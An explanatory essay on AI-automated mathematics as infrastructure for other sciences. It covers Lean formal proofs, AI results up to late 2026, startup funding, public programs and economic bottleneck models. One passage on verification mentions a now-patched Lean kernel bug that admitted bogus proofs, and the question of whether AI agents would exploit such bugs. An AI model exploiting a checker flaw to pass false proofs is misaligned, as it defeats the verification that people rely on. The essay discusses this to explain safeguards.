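# AI-automated mathematics as infrastructure for other sciences, and the case for and against it

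## What AI does in mathematics and what it would mean to call it infrastructure

AI mathematics is research mathematics (proofs, counterexamples, algorithms and conjectures) that AI systems produce wholly or largely by themselves. It was scarce until 2025 and became plentiful during 2026. Some companies, governments and researchers now expect it to become a shared input for every science, much as computing did. To judge that expectation, a reader needs to know what a mathematical result is and how to check it, and needs a definition of infrastructure strict enough that AI mathematics could fail to meet it.

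### Theorems, counterexamples and algorithms

The statement that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11 = 3 + 3 + 5, for instance) is a conjecture as long as nobody has proved it. A proof makes it a theorem. Checking examples cannot prove it, however many a computer tries, because there are always larger odd numbers left to check. But a single odd number greater than 5 that is not the sum of three primes, called a counterexample, would disprove it.

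David Hilbert gave "proof" an exact meaning about a century ago. Nesterov (2026) restates his definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* A proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B".

In published proofs, by contrast, mathematicians skip steps that they expect colleagues to fill in, and filling them in becomes a serious job when the argument is long. Harald Helfgott, a senior researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof of the three-primes statement in 2013 and then had to repair it. The argument eventually ran past 500 pages, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI.

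Other fields mostly meet mathematics through algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for computing something, and through theorems about when those algorithms work. One such algorithm is gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. The computer works out which direction is downhill on a landscape of possible errors, takes a step that way, and repeats. In 1983 the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov (a different Nesterov) proposed a faster variant whose steps also depend on the path so far. For 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles at the lowest point rather than circling it forever. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, found the proof in the autumn of 2025 by talking the problem through with ChatGPT, discarding its errors and keeping the steps that held up. By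 then, standard machine-learning software had offered Nesterov's method for years, so the theorem justified a tool that people were already using widely without it.

### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, a large collection of mathematics that Lean has already verified and that new proofs can build on. Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof so that a proof assistant can check them. It is called autoformalization when an AI system does the rewriting.

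Here is a very small formal theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_plus_even (a b j k : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * j) (hb : b = 2 * k) :
    a + b = 2 * (j + k) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state that if a is twice some number j and b is twice some number k, then a + b is twice j + k. The third line is the proof. It substitutes 2j for a and 2k for b, then multiplies out the right-hand side, so both sides become 2j + 2k. If the 2 before the bracket were a 3, Lean would stop with an error.

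Lean expands that third line into a chain of elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks them. Formal proof suits AI well because a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

The kernel cannot, however, check whether the statement is the one its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert sees this mistake in seconds in a two-line statement, but mistakes are much harder to spot when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The startup Axiom Math formalized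 the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully.

Kernels can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated one, now patched, that let a very short bogus proof through in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The usual precaution is to export a proof and run it through several independently written checkers, on the assumption that they will not all share a flaw. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes building a checker that is itself formally verified. Breitner also reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

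Formalization appeals to other sciences mainly because it catches mistakes, though *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) lists other uses: reference libraries, searching for results, collaboration, teaching, exploration and support for AI itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know a result until he has worked through it. That seems right as a point about knowledge, but chemists and engineers already take nearly all mathematics on authority, and a proof checker is a better authority than most.

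### Where AI stands in December 2026

Jeremy Avigad, who works on formal proof at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls telling audiences as late as January 2026 that AI had made no substantial difference to mathematics. By October, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reported that language models produce a decent result, sometimes an excellent one, within an hour with little or no human help.

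The best-known result so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Those checkers mattered because the code had been compiled under Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the Trail of Bits bug, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*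 (Sutherland 2026). The communities certified the proof before its new ideas were understood, and said they looked forward to work explaining them.

Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity related to the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size.

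Autoformalization has moved just as fast. In November 2025, He (2025) still described it in *Mathematics* as conceivable in the not too distant future. A large attempt by Meta in May 2026 was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company's researchers had cut the time to 30 hours. Helfgott's 500 pages have now also passed a formal check.

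### What would make it infrastructure

Infrastructure here means a shared input that many fields rely on. It is dependable and costs little per use, and its users do not need to rebuild or recheck it. Electricity fits this definition, and so does numerical software such as LAPACK, a library of linear algebra routines that dates from 1992. An engineer working out the loads on a bridge and a geneticist fitting a regression may both use LAPACK, usually through another program and often without knowing its name. They do not read its code or pay to use it.

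AI mathematics could meet the definition as a stock of verified results that anyone can look up and build on, like the software library, or as a service that proves or refutes statements on request, like the grid. *The Infinity Project*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, calls for both. It proposes a $112.5 million grant contest to formalize all of mathematics within five years, so that anyone could produce and verify proofs automatically.

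Mathematics differs from physical infrastructure in several ways, some of them to its advantage. Unlike a power station, a published theorem never wears out, and one person's use of it leaves no less for everyone else.

But theorems are not interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are, and most of them have no users. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a formal proof is not worth much if nobody uses it. Its example is a project to formalize results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February an AI company, Math, Inc., produced the formal proofs before the project's own team could finish. The team tried to tidy the machine's code, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and went back to its own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem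 to have little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so checking them was worth less than checking a new result would be. Still, the point about use holds for any library. LAPACK is useful because its developers chose general routines and gave them clear interfaces, and a collection of correct theorems doesn't automatically have either quality.

Unlike users of electricity, users of mathematics must also put their problem into mathematical form, and the guarantee covers only that form. If a biologist's model of a cell leaves out an important reaction, even a flawless proof about the model may not hold for the cell. The same limit applies to IFP's own worked example, the Western blot, a laboratory test for specific proteins that hospitals and drug developers now partly automate. Formal methods could show that the machines' software does what its designers specified, and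 perhaps that several machines work correctly in sequence, but not that the sample was clean.

### The five premises

The argument that AI mathematics will become infrastructure depends on five claims. These require different kinds of evidence, and strong evidence for one does little to support the next.

1. Supply: machines make much mathematics cheaply. Counts of results and their costs bear on this, and so do failures, which are harder to find out about. Etingof and Gerovitch caution that successes alone do not reveal how many attempts came to nothing, or how much computing and human guidance went in. It also matters what one counts. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist model", in which mathematics advances by solving problems already on a list, with a view of it as open-ended inquiry. A tally of proofs measures only the checklist.

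2. Reliability: others can use the results without rechecking them. The evidence here is the record of proof checkers, retractions and expert audits of formal statements. For a result like the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had vetted beforehand, the matter is close to settled. It is less so for the many AI papers that come with no formal proof, or with one that covers only part of the paper.

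3. Need: a lack of mathematics holds other fields back. In other words mathematics is a bottleneck, the slowest or scarcest stage, which limits the whole however fast the other stages become. Surveys can show what scientists think is slowing them down. Economic models can show how much would follow if they are right, which depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input (mathematics, say) can replace another (experiments). The history of Nesterov's method is a small warning that a missing theorem need not be a bottleneck.

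4. Transfer: results reach those fields and people there use them. History and documented cases are the best guides. Incentives may be part of the difficulty. The AI researcher Szegedy (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, remarks that most number theorists care little that elliptic curves are useful in cryptography, though they do mention it in grant proposals.

5. Access: users can get the mathematics on fair terms. Prices, conditions of use and decisions about what to release all count as evidence, as does the way holders behave when a result is worth more to them secret, which is why the cryptography findings of late 2026 matter. IFP reasoned that industry was unlikely to formalize mathematics, since mathematics "has no direct value" and has been a public good for centuries. Anthropic and Axiom Math have since done a good deal of it. That helps supply, but it also leaves a former public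 good partly in the hands of a few firms.

The backers' documents are also worth reading alongside all five, mainly as a record of what the backers expect, but they are weak evidence that those expectations are correct.

### A strong version and a modest one

People mean different things when they call AI mathematics infrastructure. In the strong version, it becomes a foundational industry for all of science. IFP comes close to this when it argues that a lack of rigorous mathematical theory holds back biology and the study of intelligence, and that supplying it could create new multibillion-dollar industries, as rigor once did for physics and computing. Szegedy describes the change in an allegory where pure mathematicians explore a jungle on foot, AI companies arrive with airplanes and later satellites, and large corporations eventually map the whole terrain for minerals and mine them. He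 expects this to appall the explorers and produce unimaginable riches.

In the modest version, AI mathematics is a useful service for fields that already rely on mathematics, such as theoretical physics, cryptography, optimization and software verification. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this view. It argues that AI can speed up mathematics and theoretical physics because experiments there are cheap, fast and digital, whereas automated laboratories still need time to mix reagents and culture cells. Some of its claims about the limits of AI in June are now out of date, but its point about laboratory work still holds because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

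Evidence about supply and reliability supports both versions equally, so even an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do little to decide between them. The versions differ in where the premises about need and transfer must hold. The modest version requires them only in fields where people already write their problems as equations or code, and it could still be true if access were uneven, as it is with commercial software. The strong version also requires them in the wet laboratory and the clinic, and it requires access on terms that a poorly funded group in either place could meet.

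## Who is paying for AI mathematics and what they expect from it

Between October 2025 and March 2026, investors put about $400 million into three startups that build AI mathematicians. The American military funds a research program with a similar aim, and the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) also work on mathematics. Nearly all of them promise benefits for science as a whole. But when the startups and their investors discuss who will pay, they mostly talk about checking software and chips, which is closer to the modest version of the infrastructure claim than to the strong one.

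### Three startups and their promises

Axiom Math has the highest valuation of the three. Its founder, Carina Hong, left a Stanford doctorate to start it, and The Information reported that she had no product yet when she began seeking $50 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports that the company had raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million by October 2025. Five months later it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Menlo Ventures led that round, and its announcement, *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026), says the money will help "bring initial products to market". The analyst site Sacra put Axiom's revenue at zero around that time.

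Harmonic, backed by Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood, raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* reported that Nvidia had joined the round, that much of the money would go to computing, and that Harmonic was not ready to say how or when it would charge for its model, Aristotle. Another news story about the round, carried by LexisNexis, calls the company "pre-revenue".

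Math, Inc. is much smaller. The page *Math* on the data site VCBacked lists a single $15 million seed round, in March 2026. The company's agent, Gauss, writes formal proofs. Dahme reports in *Why We Invested in Math Inc* that Gauss wrote 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 that September and about 200,000 the following February, using three weeks of computing each time.

Some of their promises for science are much more specific than others. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* mentions researchers already using Aristotle in cryptography, topology and scientific computing. In an interview with Thought Economics, Hong listed financial trading, physics, engineering and simulation, and noted that many early computers were essentially machines for solving differential equations. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, was more cautious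 in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). He thinks proof checkers could help people who work on black holes and general relativity make sure their mathematics is sound. For particle physics and materials science, he recommends AI that searches data for patterns without proving anything.

The boldest document is Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn*, whose slogan is "Solve math, solve everything". The company expects its agents to deliver verified solutions for protein design, materials, chips and "disease cures". It argues that these systems are too complex for a person to grasp whole, but that formal mathematics can turn the science of them into verified models and software, which machines can then work on reliably. The weak step is again going from the cell to a model of the cell. Math, Inc. distinguishes verification (the solution meets its formal specification) from validation (it does what people wanted),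 and promises both. It explains how a proof assistant provides verification, but not how it would validate a drug, which usually takes laboratory work and then a clinical trial.

Some of the investors' claims about competition no longer hold. In 2025, The Information reported that specialists had an opening because general AI models had not yet beaten human experts at advanced mathematics. In March 2026, Menlo wrote that standard language models could not replicate Axiom's way of training on its own verified proofs, and Dahme called sphere packing the largest single autoformalization ever. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, then produced far longer formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists still compete, as Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups shows. But proving theorems no longer sets them apart from general-purpose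 models, so the products they hope to sell matter more.

### Why a company would train AI on mathematics

The companies openly say that they want to improve their reasoning models, a motive that doesn't depend on anyone using the theorems. These models improve by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. The difficult part is the grading, since nobody has a quick and reliable way to score something like a business plan.

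Suppose a model can prove some hard statement only once in 500 attempts. A human grader would have to read hundreds of wrong proofs, many of them plausible, to find the right one, but a proof assistant such as Lean rejects the wrong ones automatically. The company then trains the model on the correct proof, which raises its success rate, and repeats the process with harder statements. The verified proofs also form a library that later proofs can cite. Menlo says Axiom has already generated "many orders of magnitude" more verified data than people ever wrote, and that only computing power limits the process. Harmonic's investor Sequoia Capital makes a similar case for synthetic training data in *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*.

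Hong also explained the role of cost to another of her investors, in Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*. Data on real chips and software has commercial value, so its owners charge for it or keep it to themselves, while "math is kind of free". A company that trains on mathematics and then applies the skill to chips avoids paying for most of the chip data.

That plan depends on the skill carrying over. Hong's best evidence is a score of 98.93% on a software verification benchmark where other specialized provers score 11 or 12%. Menlo adds that the model had no training in software. The result is impressive, but the benchmark is written in Lean, so the model was still proving formal statements, only about programs. Hong also expects the skill to carry over to legal reasoning, which is a bigger step. In support, she mentions good results on legal benchmarks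 and the anecdote that many top law students come from science and engineering.

The loop rewards the model for proving statements, but no checker can determine which statements are worth proving. Hong acknowledges this gap and calls conjecturing an open research problem.

If the skill carries over, a company can profit from AI mathematics even if no scientist ever uses one of its theorems. Investment in AI mathematics is therefore poor evidence that other fields are short of mathematics. The supply of theorems may also be unreliable, because a lab that produces them as a by-product of training may produce fewer once it finds a better way to train. Hong recalls that Google, OpenAI and Meta each started promising work on formal proof, then let it lapse or gave priority to other projects. Her interviewer, Matt McIlwain of Madrona, suspects that commercial pressure was the reason.

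### Famous problems as advertising

That laboratories also pursue mathematics for publicity is mostly an inference, though a fairly safe one. Few investors can judge a paper in number theory. They can all understand a perfect score on the Putnam, the North American undergraduate contest, where more than half the entrants usually score zero. Menlo's announcement gives Axiom's result its own headline and notes that only five people have managed the same in 98 years. (Hong gave the score as 90 out of 120 when she spoke to Thought Economics, and as the full 120 later.)

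The best evidence that the contest was not commercially necessary comes from Hong, who told Madrona that Axiom could probably have served a potential chip customer without winning anything, though winning was "frankly quite fun". The proof that most interested that customer ran to hundreds of lines of Lean, whereas most of the Putnam proofs took thousands.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, discusses OpenAI's announcement in August that its AI had solved ten long-open problems for roughly $2,000 of computing each. He argues that the money bought evidence of what the model can do, and OpenAI sells the model. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, then applies with unusual force because the company that profits from the measure also produces the results. The theorems are still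 true, but the incentive affects which ones get proved, because a lab that wants attention will prefer a famous conjecture to a dull inequality that some engineer needs.

Companies have begun to involve mathematicians in choosing which problems AI should work on. Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* describes a set of more than 50 number theory problems that working mathematicians selected with Harmonic and the American Institute of Mathematics. The benchmark will measure both whether a model's answers are right and whether it helps mathematicians make progress. It is still meant for mathematicians, not for the chemists or engineers who would have to rely on AI mathematics if it became infrastructure.

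### Selling proofs about software and chips

The startups' main hope of revenue is formal verification, proving that a program or circuit does what its specification requires. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Until recently this was so laborious that only organizations such as NASA and Amazon's cloud business used it much. Menlo estimates that each line of code needed 20 lines of proof, written by people with doctorates, and that the market was worth a few billion dollars a year at most. If AI makes the proofs cheap, Menlo thinks the market will become all AI-written code "that has any consequence".

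Axiom expects to start with chips. Hong says that verifying a chip takes three to four times as long as designing it, and three to four times as many people. Engineers already use automatic checkers, but the checkers' work can grow very quickly with the size of the circuit. A 64-bit counter alone has about 18 billion billion possible values. Engineers get around this by shrinking the counter by hand and checking the smaller version, but the full-size counter may not behave the same way. A proof by induction can avoid the problem by showing that the circuit is correct at the start and that, if it is correct at one step, it stays correct at the next. Axiom found that its prover could verify a circuit that a standard checker could not, though Hong added that this was one small part of a chip.

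Dahme, who invests in Math, Inc. through the venture firm Hack VC, hopes it will do for software what Cadence does for silicon. Cadence sells the tools that chip designers use to check a design before they pay to manufacture it. He acknowledges that a mistake in a finished chip is irreversible, while a software company can ship a bug and fix it later, and that no general rule requires anyone to verify AI-written code. He writes that "the central bet" is that companies will come to do so anyway. One early sign of demand is that more people than Hong expected use Axiom's free Lean tools to check blockchain programs, where a bug can lose money permanently. In SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026), the outside analyst Holger Mueller calls the approach right and says the challenge is to do it at the scale that programmers need.

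A proof about software is only as good as the specification, and most software doesn't have one. This difficulty gets little attention in these pitches. Math, Inc. plans for its AI to infer the specification from documents and code. The natural-looking but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem goes wrong at this same step, but it can be compared with the textbook statement, and a payroll system has no such statement.

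If the bet succeeds, cheap proofs would count as infrastructure, because programmers everywhere would rely on them without reading them. But the proofs would be about particular programs, and most would be mathematically dull. A company could sell millions of them without proving a theorem that a physicist or biologist wanted.

### Why the theorems themselves are hard to sell

Software companies can sell proofs about a customer's own code because nobody else needs them. But once someone publishes a general theorem, anyone can use it without paying or asking, and its author can't tell who has done so.

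Patents offer little protection for mathematical results. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary notation to another, because it would in effect have been a patent on the formula. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods "as such". Applications can be patented, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a patent on RSA encryption until 2000. RSA depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century, but proving a theorem gives no claim to a share in patents that use it. Copyright covers the wording of a proof or its Lean code, but anyone may prove the same theorem in other words.

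Selling a theorem before publication runs into a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Dahme's partial answer is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that could let Math, Inc. convince a customer that a proof exists without showing it. This works well for a guarantee about the customer's own software but less well for a general theorem. An engineer usually needs to know only that the theorem is true, and one customer can tell everybody else.

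A firm that can produce theorems has better options than selling them. It can sell access to its AI system, by subscription or by the query, and give the theorems away to show how good the system is. Firms now do roughly this. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that five journals have accepted papers based on Axiom's proofs, and Math, Inc. released its sphere-packing code. Neither company gives away everything, though. Dahme expects Math, Inc.'s "proprietary library" of proofs, which grows with each run, to keep competitors behind.

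The other option is to keep results secret. None of these companies says it plans to withhold theorems, so the motive described here is inferred. Some mathematics is worth more when competitors don't have it. If a trading firm published a faster way to price options, its rivals could use it too. Hong lists trading among the uses of AI mathematics, and Sacra reports that investors see quantitative finance as a likely source of Axiom's customers. Such customers would have good reason to ask for exclusive results.

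Published theorems will probably stay free, but having a new one proved on request probably won't be. A research group that needs a specific inequality proved must pay to use an AI system, hope somebody has already published the result, or rely on a public alternative.

### Public and charitable money

Governments have long paid for most mathematics, partly because it is hard to sell. Their newer programs also have an openly stated strategic motive.

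expMath, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, is the largest public attempt to automate mathematics described here. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025) calls the slowness of mathematics a bottleneck for problems "ranging from national security to medicine". The solicitation, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), says mathematics is slow because mathematicians have to break a problem into lemmas (smaller theorems that together prove the larger one) by hand, and then proving each lemma takes a lot of trial and error. Andrew Wiles, for example, needed more than a year to repair a gap in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

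DARPA asked some teams to build an AI collaborator that finds and proves lemmas, and others to test it. No organization could do both. In the suggested test, evaluators remove a lemma from a research paper. The AI has to work out what is missing, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. The target is to succeed on 90% of the problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand, within a 36-month program planned to start in January 2026. This tests usefulness better than a contest does, because a proof's reusability depends largely on choosing good lemmas.

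The argument about other fields is less detailed. DARPA lists hard problems with "fundamental mathematical challenges at their core", including climate models, quantum computing, food security and the safety of AI, but doesn't identify a missing theorem that holds any of them back. The first item on the list, faster ways to factor semiprimes (products of two primes), is more concrete. RSA encryption is secure only as long as this factoring is slow. DARPA strongly encourages its teams to release their software under open licenses, but doesn't say in the solicitation what should happen if open software produced a fast factoring method.

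DARPA's *expMath* program mixes public and private money. Math, Inc. (2026) thanked the program for supporting its sphere-packing work, and the program's page includes kickoff talks by the heads of Axiom, Harmonic and Math, Inc. UCLA has a $5 million contract under the program for a team that includes Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians.

Mathematics plays a smaller part in the White House's broader plan for science. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026) is a report to the President by the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its covering letter (White House, *A New Golden Age*, 2026) invokes Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, which led to the National Science Foundation. AI is the cornerstone of the strategy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. Eos reports that the accompanying budget priorities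 for 2028 list mathematics and computer science alongside physics, chemistry, engineering and other fields. The list does not itself appropriate money. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) notes that the same administration has proposed crippling cuts to research.

Japan made the most explicit economic claim for mathematics in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Its economy and education ministries jointly published a report titled in English *The Coming Era of Mathematical Capitalism*. The economy ministry's summary (METI, 2019) defines mathematical capitalism as an economy in which mathematics is the source of national wealth. The Dutch mathematics organization Platform Wiskunde Nederland, in its notice of the report (2019), quotes the line that Japan's top three science priorities are "mathematics, mathematics, and mathematics!"

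METI uses "mathematics" very broadly, to include statistics, quantum theory and even astrophysics, so the slogan is a weaker version of the infrastructure claim than it sounds. METI's concern was people. Another of its summaries observes that the American technology giants were hiring mathematicians as good as those in universities, and that "mathematician" ranked near the top of American lists of the best jobs. In 2019 the shortage was of people who could turn business problems into mathematics and solve them. AI now does much of the solving. If turning the problems into mathematics was the scarcer skill, more theorems from AI will help Japan less than the slogan implies. National statistics can't settle this. Collas cites a study that credits mathematics with 13% of British jobs in 2023, but cautions that such studies count the activity that mathematics enables rather than the value it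 adds.

Charities contribute less. The trading firm XTX Markets and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy started the AI for Math Fund in December 2024 with $9.2 million to support shared tools and datasets. IFP's proposed contest to formalize all of mathematics would cost about twelve times as much.

### Mathematicians and computing power move to companies

Ono's career shows how the balance has shifted. He held an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, had supervised 35 doctoral students, and doubted that AI could help with research. In May 2025 he went to a meeting in Berkeley to write hard problems for testing AI, and found that a ChatGPT model already had a better command of his field's papers than a graduate student would after months of study. He told Physics Today that he was depressed for much of that summer. He then joined Axiom, which his former student Hong had just founded.

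His stated reason is that he could do more for science there than by writing "20 more papers that only people in my field will read". Salary seems to explain less than one might expect, since he says his pay is similar to what Virginia gave him. He does own shares. Physics Today first reported that he had none, then corrected the article after he clarified the point. The shares don't show that his stated reason is insincere, but they are relevant when he recommends the technology.

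Others came from the frontier labs. Axiom hired François Charton, a pioneer of using language models for mathematics, from Meta. Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., used to work at OpenAI. Hong thinks mathematicians are easier to recruit than lawyers would be for a similar project, because mathematicians want the answers more than they fear the competition. Many mathematicians outside the companies are less pleased about the companies' growing influence.

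The gap in computing power is larger. Collas writes that no university can match the companies in staff or computing, and cites an estimate of $200–500 million to develop each version of a frontier model, which may be out of date in six months. UCLA's contract is $5 million for six professors and their groups, and Harmonic's whole $120 million funding round would not pay for one such model. A university can rent access to a model, but it can't decide what the next one trains on or keep an old one running after the company withdraws it.

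Universities keep one advantage, which is that their mathematicians can check an AI company's published proofs without its permission, its model or anything like its computing budget. In most fields, Collas points out, outsiders who want to check an AI company's claims must ask the company for access. Mathematicians still can't check the failed attempts and the library of unpublished proofs, which the company keeps private.

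## Economic models of research when mathematics becomes cheap

Two strands of economic theory differ on how much cheap mathematics would speed up the rest of science. Work on inventions that make further inventions easier suggests that the effects could be large, while work that treats research as a set of interdependent stages suggests that they would be small. The disagreement is largely about how well one stage can substitute for another.

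### Inventions that lead to more inventions

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the semiconductor. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give the usual criteria: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts those industries to make their own inventions. Most of the benefit tends to come from these later inventions. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor saved some coal, but it gained much more once engineers put a small motor on every machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

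Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern wrote that AI may be an "invention of a method of invention". The phrase goes back to Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. Hybridization gave breeders a way to produce a suitable variety for each region, which was worth far more than any single variety. AI mathematics fits this description quite well, because researchers use proofs and algorithms to make further discoveries.

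A method of invention matters more than a good product because it affects how fast the economy grows. A product that makes the economy 10% larger does so once. But if better research raised annual growth from 2% to 4%, after 35 years the economy would be about four times its present size instead of twice. Agrawal and colleagues would call a change of that size transformational.

Their own model divides research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. For a new drug, these might mean choosing a faulty protein, identifying a family of molecules that could bind to it, picking specific candidates, and trying them in the laboratory. The productivities of the four stages multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles overall productivity. This assumption is generous to AI mathematics, because a huge improvement in one stage improves the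 result by the same factor. But the first factor is a probability, so it can't improve without limit. A team that already finds a good question half the time can at most double its rate.

### Why one slow stage holds back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes very productive, its goods get cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened with farming. Industries that improve slowly then make up most of the economy, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. Economic growth did not accelerate as computers did.

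Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between mathematics and experiments. If mathematics becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments and researchers respond by using 2% more of it relative to experiments, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5.

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. A single round of automation then brings a one-time gain, and growth rises permanently only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. At exactly 1, even a single round raises growth permanently. Above 1, machines can replace researchers altogether and growth explodes. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural assumption, because above 1 growth would explode just from accumulating machines, even without AI.

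Computers set a precedent for cheap mathematics by making calculation almost free. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones estimates that inverting one large matrix for a statistical study by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, but progress in economics has not sped up proportionally.

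This is good evidence that vastly improving one task need not vastly improve the whole, but weaker evidence that the overall improvement was small. Modern weather forecasting and genome sequencing could not exist without cheap calculation, and nobody knows how fast science would have progressed without them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the weak-link theory for the whole American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks. They also estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later productivity growth in private business, which means the growth came mostly from using machines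 for new tasks rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did. They call their figures preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they describe as "heroic".

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the timing. In the fastest scenario it attributes to Charles Jones, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% by then, because its author thinks automation will reach the remaining tasks sooner. Both agree that the slow tasks matter, and a machine that only proves theorems would not speed up most of them.

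### A worked example

Imagine a laboratory that spends ten months on each project, one month on mathematics and nine on experiments. Let M be how productive it is at mathematics and E how productive it is at experiments, with both starting at 1. Its output, relative to where it started, is

```
output = 1 / (0.1/M + 0.9/E)
```

If M doubles, the mathematics takes half a month, the project takes nine and a half, and output rises to 1.05. If mathematics becomes instantaneous, the project still takes nine months, and output rises only to about 1.11. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a program can never save more time than that part took.

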